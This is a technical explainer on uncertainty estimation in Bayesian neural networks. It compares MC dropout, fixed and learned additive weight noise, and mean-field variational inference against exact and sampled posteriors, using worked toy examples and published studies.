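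Le Folgoc and colleagues conclude that dropout, unlike the Gaussian methods, gives the true model zero probability. This comparison is unfair because a Gaussian, like any continuous distribution, also gives zero probability to each single point. Their nonzero figure for the Gaussians is a density. It would be fairer to compare the probability of a small region around the true weights, which is positive under a Gaussian q and usually zero under dropout. Even this difference isn't decisive, because a finite set of samples from the exact posterior would fail the same test and could still give good predictions.

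Le Folgoc and colleagues' objection to the location of the points is stronger. They point out that dropout produces the many separate peaks Gal and Ghahramani expected in the predictive distribution for any data, so the presence of these peaks alone doesn't show an advantage over a single Gaussian. Once training has chosen m, all the other points follow from setting some of its entries to zero.

In the one-weight network, for example, the exact posterior has one peak at 2 with a standard deviation of 0.30. Dropout with p = ½ and the matching weight decay learns m = 2, so half the passes use a weight of 2 and half use zero, which is 6.6 posterior standard deviations from the peak. The average weight is 1, so even the mean prediction is wrong, whereas additive noise gives the correct mean. In a larger network, other units can compensate for a missing one, which reduces the error in the mean.

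Le Folgoc and colleagues suggest another interpretation, in which dropout changes the model. Each weight has a random on-off switch, and the probability p is part of the prior. Training finds a single best value for each weight, and each prediction uses switches drawn from their prior. This gives a valid ELBO if the weights are ordinary parameters and only the switches are random, because the switches have the same distribution under q as under the prior, which makes the KL divergence zero.

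But dropout's distribution over the switches is a very poor approximation to their posterior, because it never changes with the data. In the one-weight network with m = 2, the ten observations are e²⁴ (about 26 billion) times as probable with the switch on as with it off. Bayes' rule would therefore leave the switch on almost all the time, but dropout still turns it off in half the passes.

A shared Gaussian multiplier allows a similar reading. Hron and colleagues note that if only the multipliers are random, the ELBO is valid for the multipliers, but the weights have no prior or other regularization, so the risk of overfitting is high.

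### When additive noise is singular

Independent Gaussian noise on every weight gives a positive density to every setting of the weights. A Gaussian prior does the same, so the two distributions assign probability zero to the same sets, and the KL divergence between them is finite. The table shows where different kinds of noise place probability for a row of two weights.

| Noise | Where q puts its probability | KL from a Gaussian prior |
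|---|---|---|
| Dropout | Two points, m and the origin | Infinite |
| One Gaussian multiplier for the row | The line through m and the origin | Infinite |
| A Gaussian multiplier for each weight | The whole plane, if neither mean is zero | Finite |
| Independent additive noise on both weights | The whole plane | Finite |
| Additive noise on the first weight only | A line parallel to the first axis | Infinite |
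| The same additive noise on both weights | A diagonal line through m | Infinite |

As the last two rows show, additive noise can be singular too. Correlated noise avoids this as long as no combination of the weights stays fixed, which requires at least as many independent random numbers as weights. A program breaks this condition if it saves time by adding one random number to a whole row of weights, or if it adds no noise to the biases.

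As before, the remedy for noiseless weights is to treat them as fixed parameters, so the spread excludes their uncertainty. For instance, if only the output weights are noisy, the ELBO is that of a Bayesian linear regression on features the hidden layers learned. Gal and Ghahramani describe dropout in only some layers in a similar way, as a mixture of Bayesian estimates and single most probable values. Weight decay can still be applied to the fixed parameters, but as an ordinary penalty outside the KL divergence.

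### Singular weights with a valid ELBO

A distribution can also be singular over the weights and still have a finite KL divergence, if the prior and q are defined on other variables. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, write each table of weights as a product of two narrower tables, W = ABᵀ. If W is 128 × 128 and A and B have 15 columns each, they contain 3,840 numbers in total instead of 16,384. Every W they can produce has rank at most 15, and such tables occupy zero volume among all 128 × 128 tables, so the distribution of W is singular relative to a Gaussian prior on its entries.

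Toure and Stephens avoid this problem by giving the factors A and B their own priors and adding independent Gaussian noise of learned size to every entry of both. The KL divergence between q and the prior over the factors is finite, and the likelihood depends on the factors only through W, so the ELBO is a true lower bound on the marginal likelihood of the low-rank model. Moving from the factors to W can't increase a KL divergence, so the distribution that q implies for W is at least as close to the posterior over W as q is to the posterior over A and B.

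Unlike the shared multiplier, this approach gives every number in the factors both a prior and learned noise. It also correlates weights that share a factor, which independent noise on W can't do. But the posterior is for the low-rank model, so it leaves out uncertainty about whether a higher rank would be better. Toure and Stephens also multiply the KL divergence by an adjustable constant and recommend tuning it on validation data. If the tuned value differs from the one that matches the loss, the objective is no longer the ELBO.

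The low-rank network was tested on predicting deaths in intensive care, with newborns as unfamiliar cases for a model trained on adults. A useful uncertainty estimate should be higher for the newborns. A randomly chosen newborn got a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen adult 80% of the time with the low-rank network, 77% with Bayes by Backprop using full weight tables, and 74% with an ensemble of five networks. But on adults, the low-rank network had the worst average negative log-likelihood of the three, at 0.43 against 0.40 and 0.30.

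## Does the spread of noisy predictions measure what the network does not know?

When the programmer fixes the noise size in advance, training adjusts only the weight values on which the noise is centred. The spread of the predictions then depends on how much the output changes when the weights change slightly. This sensitivity can be low for inputs unlike anything in the training data and high for inputs the network was trained on many times.

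### A formula for the spread

Let g(x) be the gradient of the network's output in its weights, measured at the trained means m. It is a list of J numbers, one per weight, each giving the change in the output at input x per unit change in that weight. If the noise is small, the output is close to a straight-line function of it:

f(x; m + z) ≈ f(x; m) + g(x)·z

The first term is the same on every pass. The entries of z are independent with variance s², so their contributions to the variance add up:

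Var f(x) ≈ s² ‖g(x)‖²

For example, a network with a single ReLU unit computes f = v·max(0, wx + b), with v = 2, w = 1 and b = 0. At x = 3 the output is 6, and its gradient is 3 for v, 6 for w and 2 for b. The squares add up to 49, so noise of size 0.05 gives the output a standard deviation of 0.05 × 7 = 0.35. The term the approximation omits adds only 0.05% to the variance.

In the formula, the training data affect the spread only through m, so two datasets that lead to the same trained weights give the same spread, even if one has 10 examples and the other 10,000.

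Training with noise does give the data some influence over the spread. If the network fits well, the noise adds roughly s²‖g(x)‖² to the expected squared error at each training input, so training can make the spread lower there than elsewhere. But the loss averages this term over the training examples, so the penalty on spread doesn't get stronger as the dataset grows.

### What the data should do to the spread

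In the posterior, the data determine how far each combination of weights can move. For regression, a standard Gaussian approximation to the posterior around the trained weights has covariance

C = (τ Σₙ g(xₙ)g(xₙ)ᵀ + I/s₀²)⁻¹

and the variance of the output at x is g(x)ᵀ C g(x). Each training example makes the posterior narrower in the direction of its own gradient. An input whose gradient resembles those of the training examples gets a low variance, while one whose gradient points in a new direction keeps most of its prior variance, s₀²‖g(x)‖². Noise of fixed size replaces C with s²I, which is the same in every direction and for every dataset.

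*Approximate Inference Turns Deep Networks into Gaussian Processes* (Khan, Abedi and colleagues, 2019) proves that this Gaussian is the exact posterior of a linear model with the gradients as features and suitably adjusted outputs. The linear model is equivalent to a Gaussian process with covariance s₀² g(x)·g(x′). Before any observations, its variance at x is s₀²‖g(x)‖², which is the fixed-noise formula with s₀ in place of s. The spread of a noisy network's predictions therefore has the form of a prior variance. Training has shaped the features, but the step in which observations reduce the variance is missing.

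A straight line, f(x) = a + bx, shows how much this matters. Its gradient with respect to (a, b) is always (1, x), so both formulas are exact. Suppose there are 50 observations at x = 4 and 50 at x = 6, with τ = 1 and standard normal priors on a and b.

| Input x | Posterior standard deviation | Standard deviation with noise of size 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.20 |

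This noise size gives about the right spread in the middle of the data. At x = 0, where there are no data, the noisy line has its smallest spread, which is too small by a factor of more than 20. The posterior can be narrow at x = 5 and wide at x = 0 because a and b are correlated in it. If the slope is a little too high, the intercept must be lower to compensate, and independent noise lacks this correlation.

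### More data, same noise

The one-weight network shows what happens as data accumulate. Its exact posterior standard deviation after N observations is 1/√(N + 1).

| Observations | Exact standard deviation | Fixed noise | Ratio of noise to exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 399 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.05 | 1.6 |
| 100,000 | 0.0032 | 0.05 | 16 |

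The same noise spreads predictions too narrowly for small datasets and too widely for large ones. The spread is correct at 399 observations only by coincidence.

Ian Osband, a reinforcement-learning researcher, raised this objection to dropout in a 2016 workshop paper. Two years later, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer turned it into a short lemma in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Copying every example in the dataset any number of times leaves the dropout distribution unchanged, because the training loss is an average over the examples plus a penalty, and copying doesn't change the average. They admit that the lemma is "somewhat contrived", but it matters in practice because an agent that explores when it is uncertain can't tell from dropout whether it has seen something once or a thousand times. The argument doesn't depend on switching units off, so it also applies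 to additive noise of fixed size.

Osband's conclusion still holds if the weight decay falls as N rises, which the variational argument requires, instead of staying constant as in the lemma. Suppose we copy the ten observations of the one-weight network to make twenty, and leave the decay at 0.05. The implied precision then falls from 1 to 0.5, so under that model the twenty observations carry no more information than the ten did, and even the exact posterior wouldn't narrow. If we instead halve the decay, the best m moves from 2 to 2.10 and the exact standard deviation falls from 0.30 to 0.22, but the noise is still 0.05.

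### What sets the size of dropout's spread

Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, corrected and extended Osband's calculation. Their network has no input and simply adds up K weights, each of which dropout keeps with probability p. If the average of the training targets is ȳ and all the weights converge to the same value, the variance across passes is

Var f = Kp(1 − p)ȳ² / (Kp + 1 − p)²

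The spread of the predictions depends on the dropout rate, the width of the network and the size of the target, but not on the number of observations or how noisy they are.

Verdoja and Kyrki checked the formula with 500 weights and two datasets, each with 3,200 observations centred on 10. The standard deviation was 1 in the first dataset and 10 in the second, so the uncertainty in the mean should be about 0.018 and 0.18. At a dropout rate of 0.2, the formula gives a spread of 0.22 for both datasets, and the trained networks had spreads of 0.24 and 0.28. Raising the rate to 0.5 roughly doubled the networks' spreads. The experiments didn't vary the number of observations, so the evidence that this number has no effect on the spread comes from the formula.

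The spread's dependence on ȳ is perhaps its strangest property. This network would give a temperature of 10 degrees Celsius a standard deviation of 0.22 degrees, and the same temperature in kelvins, 283, one of 6.3. Verdoja and Kyrki also trained nonlinear networks on a noisy constant function. When the output layer had a bias, training set all the weights to zero and stored the constant in the bias, leaving no spread. Without the bias, the spread was the same for every x and grew with the dropout rate. On functions that varied with x, the spread was larger where the output was larger. Verdoja and Kyrki suggest using dropout only in the inner layers when outputs vary widely, because later nonlinear layers can weaken this dependence on output size.

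Additive noise avoids part of the problem. In the linear network it would give a variance of Ks², which doesn't depend on ȳ but doubles when the width doubles. In a network with hidden units, however, the output is c + v·h, where c is the output bias, v holds the output weights and h the hidden values, so an output far from c requires large hidden values or large output weights. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, noise on the output weights contributes a standard deviation of at least s|f(x) − c|/‖v‖. With s = 0.05, ‖v‖ = 2 and an output 10 units from the bias, this minimum is 0.25. More data can lower it only by changing the trained weights.

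### Learning the dropout rate

Defenders of MC dropout reply that the rate is part of q, so the user should fit it to the data. *Deep Insights*, a chapter of Gal's 2016 doctoral thesis, shows that this works in the limit for linear regression. As the number of observations goes to infinity, the rate that maximises the ELBO falls to zero and q collapses to a single point, as the posterior does.

Trying many dropout rates takes a lot of computation for large networks, and an agent that keeps collecting data would have to repeat the search. Gal, Hron and Kendall therefore learn the rate by gradient descent along with the weights in *Concrete Dropout* (2017). They thank Osband for discussions that led to the work.

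Their loss includes the entropy of the random switches, which ordinary dropout training can omit because it is constant at a fixed rate. For a layer that applies dropout to K inputs, this entropy has a weight of K/N, where N is the number of training examples, and it pushes the rate toward 0.5. With 1,024 inputs, the weight is about 100 for 10 examples and about 0.1 for 10,000. As the data grow, the fit to the data therefore has more influence relative to the entropy and lowers the rate.

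A switch that is either on or off has no useful derivative with respect to its rate, so Gal and colleagues replace it with a continuous one. They draw u uniformly between 0 and 1 and calculate

z = sigmoid((ln r − ln(1 − r) + ln u − ln(1 − u))/t)

where r is the dropout rate and t is a small constant, 0.1 in their code. They then multiply the unit by 1 − z. With r = 0.2, a draw of u = 0.5 gives a z of about 0.000001, which keeps the unit, and u = 0.9 gives 0.9997, which almost removes it. Only draws near 0.8 give intermediate values, and the formula is smooth in r.

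Gal and colleagues tested the method on points from the line y = 2x + 8 with observation noise of standard deviation 1. As the dataset grew from 10 to 10,000 points, the learned rates fell from near 0.5 to between 0.2 and 0.4, the spread across passes shrank, and the estimated observation noise approached its true value. In a task of balancing a pendulum on a cart, the rates and the spread also fell as the agent gathered experience. These results answer Osband's objection that the spread can't respond to the amount of data.

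With Concrete Dropout, the spread may not shrink at the right speed as data accumulate. Osband and colleagues point out in a footnote that the method has no guarantee on its rate of convergence or its error relative to exact inference. The one-weight network shows how large that error can be. After ten observations, the dropout rate that maximises the objective is e⁻²², or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the standard deviation of q is 0.00003, whereas exact inference gives 0.30. Dropout can represent uncertainty about this weight only by sometimes setting it to zero, a value the data have already made very implausible. The error is less extreme in larger networks, because other units can compensate when one is dropped.

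The ELBO can also select a poor dropout rate. In *Deep Insights*, Gal trained networks with four hidden layers of 1,024 units on 5,000 noisy points, at several dropout rates. When the assumed precision was 20 or 50, rates with a higher ELBO also had a higher test likelihood. When it was 10, a rate of 0.5 had a higher ELBO than no dropout but a worse test likelihood. Yet 10 was the dataset's true precision, according to *Uncertainty Quality*, another chapter of the thesis. The results at 50 were probably better because the assumed observation noise was too low and dropout made up the difference. Gal observed that these networks couldn't capture the full range of the noise without dropout, and that raising the rate helped. If so, the dropout spread represented randomness in the data, which model uncertainty is meant to exclude.

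Learning the noise scale also cannot change where the spread is wide. With additive noise and given trained weights, changing a shared scale s multiplies the standard deviation at every input by the same factor. For the straight line in the earlier table, the ELBO is highest at s = 0.027, which makes the spread too wide at x = 5 (0.14) and leaves it about 17 times too narrow at x = 0. Dropout with a separate rate for each layer is a little more flexible, but it still has only a few adjustable numbers to match a posterior over thousands of weights.

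### A gap in the training data

A useful measure of uncertainty should rise inside a gap in the training data, and a dataset with a gap in the middle tests this directly. *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation* (Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik, 2025) compared MC dropout with two reference methods on such data. The inputs lay between −1.3 and 1.3, with none from −0.5 to 0.5, and the outputs came from a sine wave plus a random quadratic curve. The training sets had 15, 50 or 150 points, with observation noise of 0.05 in the main comparison.

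The MC dropout network had two hidden layers of 32 ReLU units and a dropout rate of 0.15. One reference was a Gaussian process with a squared exponential covariance, whose settings the researchers fitted to the data. The other was a Bayesian neural network with two hidden layers of tanh units, whose weights they sampled with the No-U-Turn Sampler, a Markov chain method.

At all three dataset sizes, the 95% intervals of both references were narrow near the data and wider in the gap and beyond the ends of the data. The intervals from MC dropout had nearly the same width everywhere. More data improved the average prediction of all three methods, including in the gap, but it didn't make the dropout intervals match the shape of the reference intervals. With 50 points and observation noise of 0.2, the dropout intervals became wider across the whole range but remained nearly uniform in width.

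Djupskås and colleagues then repeated the training from different random starting weights. The average curve changed from network to network, but each network's own spread stayed flat. When they pooled the predictions from several networks, the combined spread widened in the gap and outside the data, much like the references, because the networks agreed where there were data to fit and disagreed elsewhere. The shape was even closer to the references when the networks were trained without dropout, so the useful information seems to have come from the disagreement between networks rather than from the noise within each one. Pooling also removes the main practical advantage of MC dropout, that it requires training only one network.

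A test with two inputs gave the same result. The training data surrounded an empty circle. The Gaussian process had 500 training points and the dropout network had 10,000, so that both fitted the data about equally well. The variance of the Gaussian process rose inside the circle. The dropout network made large errors there, but its variance was the same as elsewhere.

The study used a single dropout rate, so it doesn't show what a learned rate would have done. It also kept the weight decay fixed across dataset sizes, although under the variational argument it should be ten times smaller for 150 points than for 15. The MC dropout and Markov chain networks used different activation functions, so the two methods were not approximating the same posterior. This difference probably doesn't explain the flat spread outside the data, because in Gal's experiments the spread of ReLU networks grew far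 from the data while that of tanh networks stayed bounded. The study compares widths mostly through plots and gives no numerical measure of how much each method's spread widened in the gap.

An earlier test by Gal was somewhat more favourable. In *Uncertainty Quality*, a ReLU network with five hidden layers filled in missing stretches of a solar irradiance record. Its dropout spread increased over those stretches, but it was much smaller than that of a Gaussian process on the same data. Gal wrote that the method "underestimates model uncertainty considerably here". The spread from MC dropout can therefore widen somewhat in a gap, depending on the network and dataset, but neither experiment found as much widening as a Gaussian process would give.

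### The missing test for additive noise

Nobody appears to have published an equivalent test for additive weight noise of fixed size, with a gap in the data, several dataset sizes and a sampled posterior for comparison. Yuan and colleagues used simulated data with no gap and only one dataset size.

In *Uncertainty Quality*, Gal tested independent Gaussian noise on the weights, with one learned noise size per layer, on the same 5,000 noisy points as before. Far from the data, the spread grew in ReLU networks but not in networks with tanh or sigmoid units. The networks with 1,024 units per layer also seemed to underfit, while those with 128 didn't. The experiment shows that the activation function strongly affects the spread from additive noise, but not whether the spread is the right size, because Gal didn't compute an exact posterior for these networks.

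The gradient formula suggests what a gap test would find. In a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and a single input, the squared gradient norm is

‖g(x)‖² = Σ hₖ² + (x² + 1) Σ vₖ²

where the first sum covers all hidden units and the second only those that are switched on at x. (An output bias would add 1.) Both parts tend to grow as x moves away from zero in either direction. In a gap centred on zero, like the one that Djupskås and colleagues used, the spread from small additive noise would therefore probably be lower than at the data on either side. Training could counteract this by making the output less sensitive at the training inputs, but the penalty it applies is proportional to s², so with small noise the effect may be weak.

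## How close to the posterior can independent noise get when its size is learned?

Fixed-size noise approximates the posterior poorly, partly because the programmer chooses the size before seeing the data. Bayes by Backprop removes that fault by learning a separate noise size for every weight, maximising the full ELBO, including the entropy term. It still makes the mean-field assumption that the noise in each weight is independent, and this assumption alone can make a network too uncertain about some inputs and too confident about others.

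### Two weights and one sum

Take a network with two weights that computes y = (w₁ + w₂)x. Suppose x = 1 in all 10 observations, τ = 1 and both weights have standard normal priors. The data determine the sum of the weights quite well but carry no information about their difference, because raising w₁ by 1 and lowering w₂ by 1 leaves every prediction unchanged.

In the exact posterior, the two weights have a correlation of −0.91, which independent noise can't reproduce. The negative ELBO depends on s₁, the noise size of the first weight, as 5.5s₁² − ln s₁ plus a constant. This is the same expression as in the one-weight network, so each weight gets a variance of 1/11. That is the variance w₁ would have in the exact posterior if we knew w₂.

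| Quantity | Exact variance | Mean-field variance | Ratio of mean-field to exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ alone | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| w₁ + w₂ | 0.095 | 0.18 | 1.9 |
| w₁ − w₂ | 2.0 | 0.18 | 0.09 |

At the training input, the prediction is the sum of the two weights, and its standard deviation under q is 1.4 times too large. If the weights had separate inputs, the prediction for a new case with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1 would be their difference, and its standard deviation would be 3.3 times too small. Even so, this q is as close to the posterior as independent Gaussian noise can get, at 0.88 nats.

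More data doesn't help. After 1,000 observations, the variance of the sum is still too large by a factor of two, the variance of the difference is too small by a factor of about 1,000, and the divergence has grown to 3.1 nats.

### Too wide where the data are

*Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) proves that mean-field inference overestimates uncertainty for predictions on data like the training data. Statisticians usually warn that it underestimates uncertainty, because the KL divergence from q to the posterior heavily penalises a q that puts probability where the posterior has almost none, but only lightly penalises one that leaves out part of the posterior. The first row of the table is consistent with that warning.

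The setting is linear regression with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior of equal width for all weights, where the noise variance and prior width are known. The exact posterior is then Gaussian, and the best mean-field q has the correct mean, so only the variances can differ. The main theorem is that the predictive variance of q, averaged over the training inputs, is at least as large as the exact one. For test inputs that are equally likely to point in any direction, q is too narrow on average, which agrees with the usual view.

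An identity in the paper makes it easy to see why. With J weights and a prior standard deviation of s₀, it can be written as

τ Σₙ Var f(xₙ) + (1/s₀²) Σⱼ Var(wⱼ) = J

where Var f(xₙ) is the variance of the prediction at training input n, without observation noise. The equation holds for the exact posterior and also for the best mean-field q. Mean-field inference makes the variances of the individual weights too small, so the variances at the training inputs have to be too large to keep the total at J. In the two-weight example, the exact posterior gives 0.95 + 1.05 = 2 and the mean-field q gives 1.82 + 0.18 = 2.

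The error can become very large when many weights jointly determine one prediction. Suppose J weights all receive the input 1/√J, so the input vector always has length 1, and there are again 10 observations with τ = 1. The prior variance of the prediction is 1, and the exact posterior variance is 0.09 for any J. The mean-field variance is 1/(1 + 10/J), which is 0.17 for 2 weights, 0.91 for 100 and 0.99 for 1,024. With 1,024 weights, the mean-field variance is only 1% below the prior variance, while the exact posterior variance is 91% below it. The mean-field variance approaches the prior variance as J grows because the length of the input vector is fixed. If each weight received an input of 1 regardless of J, the mean-field variance of each weight would stay at 1/11.

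Odgers and colleagues found the same pattern in curve fitting with bell-shaped basis functions. With 16 functions the mean-field intervals resembled the exact ones, but with 1,024 they were far too wide, although the exact posterior hardly changed. They also rescaled the variance of q to bring its predictions as close as possible to the exact ones. On Kin8nm, the robot-arm dataset, the best scaling factor was below 1 for training data and similar test data, and often above 1 for test data from a different region. In the two-weight example, the factor is 0.52 for the sum and 11 for the difference, so no single factor can correct both.

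The theorem applies to a neural network only to the extent that the network is close to linear in its weights near their trained values. Odgers and colleagues give preliminary evidence from two real networks, which they trained with learned noise on a sine curve. The network with 512 units per layer had much wider intervals than the one with 16. They didn't compute exact posteriors for these networks, so the comparison doesn't show how far the intervals are from the exact ones.

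### Too narrow between clusters

A gap in the training data produces the opposite error. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2019) proves that, in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, independent Gaussian noise of any size fails to represent the uncertainty caused by the lack of data in some gaps.

The core of the proof is a short calculation. Hold the first-layer weights fixed and let hₖ(x) be the value of hidden unit k. Independent noise on the output weights, with size sₖ for unit k and s_b for the output bias, gives

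Var f(x) = Σₖ sₖ² hₖ(x)² + s_b²

Each hₖ is zero on one side of a threshold and rises in a straight line on the other, so its square is convex in x, and so is the sum. A convex function can't be higher between two points than at both of them. The exact posterior avoids this restriction because correlations between the output weights add terms that can be negative.

Noise in the first layer adds a non-convex part to the variance, but Foong and colleagues show that the variance is still bounded. If two inputs lie on a line through the origin, on opposite sides of it, then the variance at any point between them that is closer to the origin than both is at most the sum of the variances at the two inputs. For example, if the standard deviation is 0.1 at x = −1 and at x = 1, it can't exceed about 0.14 at x = 0. The same bound applies to lines that cross one of the coordinate planes at a right angle.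 It doesn't cover a gap between two clusters on the same side of the origin. For MC dropout without dropout on the inputs, the variance is convex everywhere.

Both theorems hold for any means and noise sizes, so a better prior or optimiser can't help. They also cover noise of fixed size. The gradient formula suggested that such noise would spread predictions too little in a gap around zero. For networks with one hidden layer, the theorem puts a strict limit on that spread, without assuming the noise is small.

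Foong and colleagues sampled the posterior of a network with 50 hidden units using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a Markov chain method that makes long moves by simulating a particle moving over the posterior surface. The standard deviation of the network's output was much larger between two clusters of data than at the clusters, and it almost matched that of the corresponding Gaussian process. The mean-field network, by contrast, was as confident between the clusters as at the data.

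*'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) uses a network with only two ReLU units to show what mean-field noise misses. Across posterior samples, the kinks in the network's curve move between two data points while the curve still passes close to both. This requires the weights to move together, because independent noise large enough to shift the kinks also shifts the curve at the data.

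### What depth can repair

Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020), in *Liberty or Depth*, reply that these are problems of shallow networks. People care about the distribution over functions, and a deep network can turn independent noise on its weights into correlated changes in the function it computes.

In the two-weight example, let a hidden layer without an activation function compute x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and give these values the output weights c and v. The total weights on x₁ and x₂ are then c + v and c − v, so their sum is 2c and their difference is 2v. Independent noise with variance 1/42 on c and 1/2 on v therefore gives the sum and difference their exact variances, 0.095 and 2, which independent noise on w₁ and w₂ could not do.

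For linear networks with at least three layers of weights, Farquhar and colleagues prove that independent noise can produce a correlation between every pair of entries in the product of the weight tables. They also prove that the distributions of such products include a structured family of correlated Gaussians that researchers often use for q, but they don't show that every correlation pattern is possible. Their result for nonlinear networks is weaker. It holds within a region where the network is linear, and requires an activation function that, unlike ReLU, doesn't switch units off completely.

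A further proposition states that, for networks with two hidden layers, some independent noise distribution matches the posterior's predictive density at each input as closely as we like, provided the second layer can be as wide as necessary. Foong and colleagues prove a related result for the mean and variance, for both Gaussian noise and dropout. In their proof, one hidden unit sets the mean and another sets the standard deviation, while the noise on nearly all the other weights is made very small.

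Such constructions exist, but training may not find them, because the ELBO penalizes very small noise. In the example with c and v, the four first-layer weights must stay close to 1 or −1. With noise of size 0.01 and standard normal priors, they add 18 nats to the KL divergence, far more than the 0.88 nats of error the construction was meant to remove. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say their proposition doesn't establish that variational inference will find a good q.

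They therefore tested it on posteriors sampled with long Markov chains, using networks with about 1,000 parameters trained on a simple two-class problem. They fitted two Gaussians to the samples around one peak, one with correlations and one without. Leaving out the correlations made the approximation a lot worse in shallow networks, but had much less effect in deep ones. This is good evidence that some peaks of a deep network's posterior are nearly mean-field. But the test compares two Gaussians over the weights, and doesn't measure the error in predictions far from the data.

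Farquhar and colleagues also compare published results on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs. For SWAG, a method that fits a Gaussian to the weights visited late in training, accuracy was the same or slightly better without correlations between weights, but calibration error rose from 0.020 to 0.046 with one network and from 0.028 to 0.057 with another. They describe this as marginally worse, although the error roughly doubled. Of two variational methods, the one without correlations was better calibrated.

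Foong and colleagues measured predictive uncertainty in the gap between clusters of data, for networks of increasing depth. The standard deviation there under both mean-field inference and MC dropout was often ten times smaller than that of the matching Gaussian process, and greater depth didn't improve it. When they started training from a q that already had the right mean and variance in the gap, maximising the ELBO removed the extra uncertainty. This is the strongest evidence against the argument from depth, at least for small regression problems, because it shows that the objective moves q away from a good solution.

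The missing uncertainty can do harm when a program uses its uncertainty estimates to decide which data to collect. On a dataset about ship engines, Foong and colleagues started with five labelled examples, then 50 times added the example with the highest predictive variance. The numbers are root mean squared errors on test data, where always predicting the average gives about 1.

| Method | Hidden layers | Most uncertain examples | Random examples |
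|---|---|---|---|
| Matching Gaussian process | 1 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Mean-field noise | 1 | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| MC dropout | 1 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Matching Gaussian process | 4 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Mean-field noise | 4 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| MC dropout | 4 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

With one hidden layer, using the mean-field uncertainty to choose examples was far worse than choosing at random, because it selected no examples at all from several clusters near the centre of the data. With four layers, it was no worse than choosing at random, but it had almost none of the benefit of using the Gaussian process.

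### Wide networks that ignore the data

*Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2022) proves that as the width K grows, the predictions of the best mean-field q converge to those of the prior, so in the limit the data have no effect on them. The exact posterior's predictions instead converge to those of the matching Gaussian process posterior, which does fit the data.

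The theorem has several conditions:

- The activation function is odd, meaning σ(−a) = −σ(a), and its slope is bounded. Tanh qualifies, and an extension covers the sigmoid.
- The observation noise is Gaussian with constant variance.
- The dataset stays fixed while the width grows.
- Every weight has a standard normal prior, and the network divides by √K after each hidden layer, as it must for the Gaussian process limit to exist.
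- The q is the one that maximises the ELBO, with both means and noise sizes free.

An output bias can still learn the average of the observations, but nothing more.

The proof starts from the fact that q could always equal the prior. Any other q can improve the fit by only a limited amount, so the best q is within a fixed number of nats of the prior, however wide the network is. The squared means of all the weights therefore add up to at most twice that number. With an odd activation function, a hidden unit whose incoming weights have mean zero also averages zero, so the average prediction can differ from zero only if weights in both layers have nonzero means. Since the sum of squares is limited and the output is divided by √K, the average prediction shrinks in proportion to 1/√K.

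For one hidden layer, a single input at x = 1 and a divergence of 10 nats, the paper's bound on the average prediction is 0.94 at a width of 100, 0.094 at 10,000 and 0.0094 at a million. Real networks reach the prior at smaller widths than the bound suggests. With observations at −1 and +1, Coker and colleagues found that networks more than about 1,000 units wide had an average prediction within roughly 0.01 of zero.

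Much of this argument also holds when s is fixed instead of learned. If the weight decay matches the prior, the possible gain in fit still limits the sum of squared means, and symmetric noise still averages out. As a tanh network gets very wide, its average prediction therefore still goes to zero, while the spread of its predictions settles at a value set by s instead of the prior. With weaker decay, this happens only at greater widths.

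Yuan and colleagues used the wide limit to connect weight noise to Gaussian processes. For the networks in this theorem, increasing the width brings the prior closer to a Gaussian process, but it also makes the best independent noise around the weights reflect the data less.

In a ReLU network, the best q doesn't always return to the prior as the network gets wider. A ReLU unit has a positive average output even when its incoming weights average zero, so shifting each of the K output weights by 1/√K changes the average prediction while adding only half a nat to the KL divergence from the prior. Coker and colleagues use this to construct a dataset on which the best q doesn't return to the prior. On the other datasets they tried, wider ReLU networks still fitted worse, though not always because they approached the prior.

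The proof guarantees failure only when the width K is much larger than the number of training examples N raised to the number of hidden layers plus one. For 1,000 examples and one hidden layer, that means a width far above a million. The theorem explains a tendency to underfit, but doesn't predict how badly a network of ordinary width will do.

### Comparison with a sampled posterior

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran the largest direct test. They used HMC on 512 specialised processors to sample the posterior of a 20-layer network on the CIFAR-10 images. Each sample took about 70,000 gradient calculations on the full training set, and the whole run used as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the data.

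They used two measures to compare these samples with methods that need less compute. Agreement is the percentage of test images for which two methods choose the same class. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities, averaged over images. The HMC row compares one chain with the other two, so it shows the best result we could reasonably expect.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Agreement with HMC (%) | Total variation from HMC |
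|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.64 | 94.01 | 0.074 |
| 50 separately trained networks | 88.49 | 91.52 | 0.115 |
| Mean-field noise | 86.45 | 88.75 | 0.136 |
| One ordinary network | 83.44 | 85.48 | 0.190 |

Mean-field noise was closer to the posterior than a single network, but further away than an ensemble of networks trained without variational inference. Its predictions were also more confident than HMC's. This seems to contradict Odgers and colleagues' result, because the test images resembled the training images.

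The contradiction probably comes from the shape of the posterior. The theorem by Odgers and colleagues compares q with a Gaussian, which has one peak, while a neural network usually has many separate good solutions. Suppose a weight's posterior has two equal peaks, at −2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 0.3. A Gaussian q that matches one peak exactly is 0.69 nats from the posterior. A wide Gaussian with the same overall mean and variance as the posterior is 7.4 nats away, because it puts much of its probability in the empty region around zero. Variational inference therefore fits one peak and misses the other, along with any disagreement between them.

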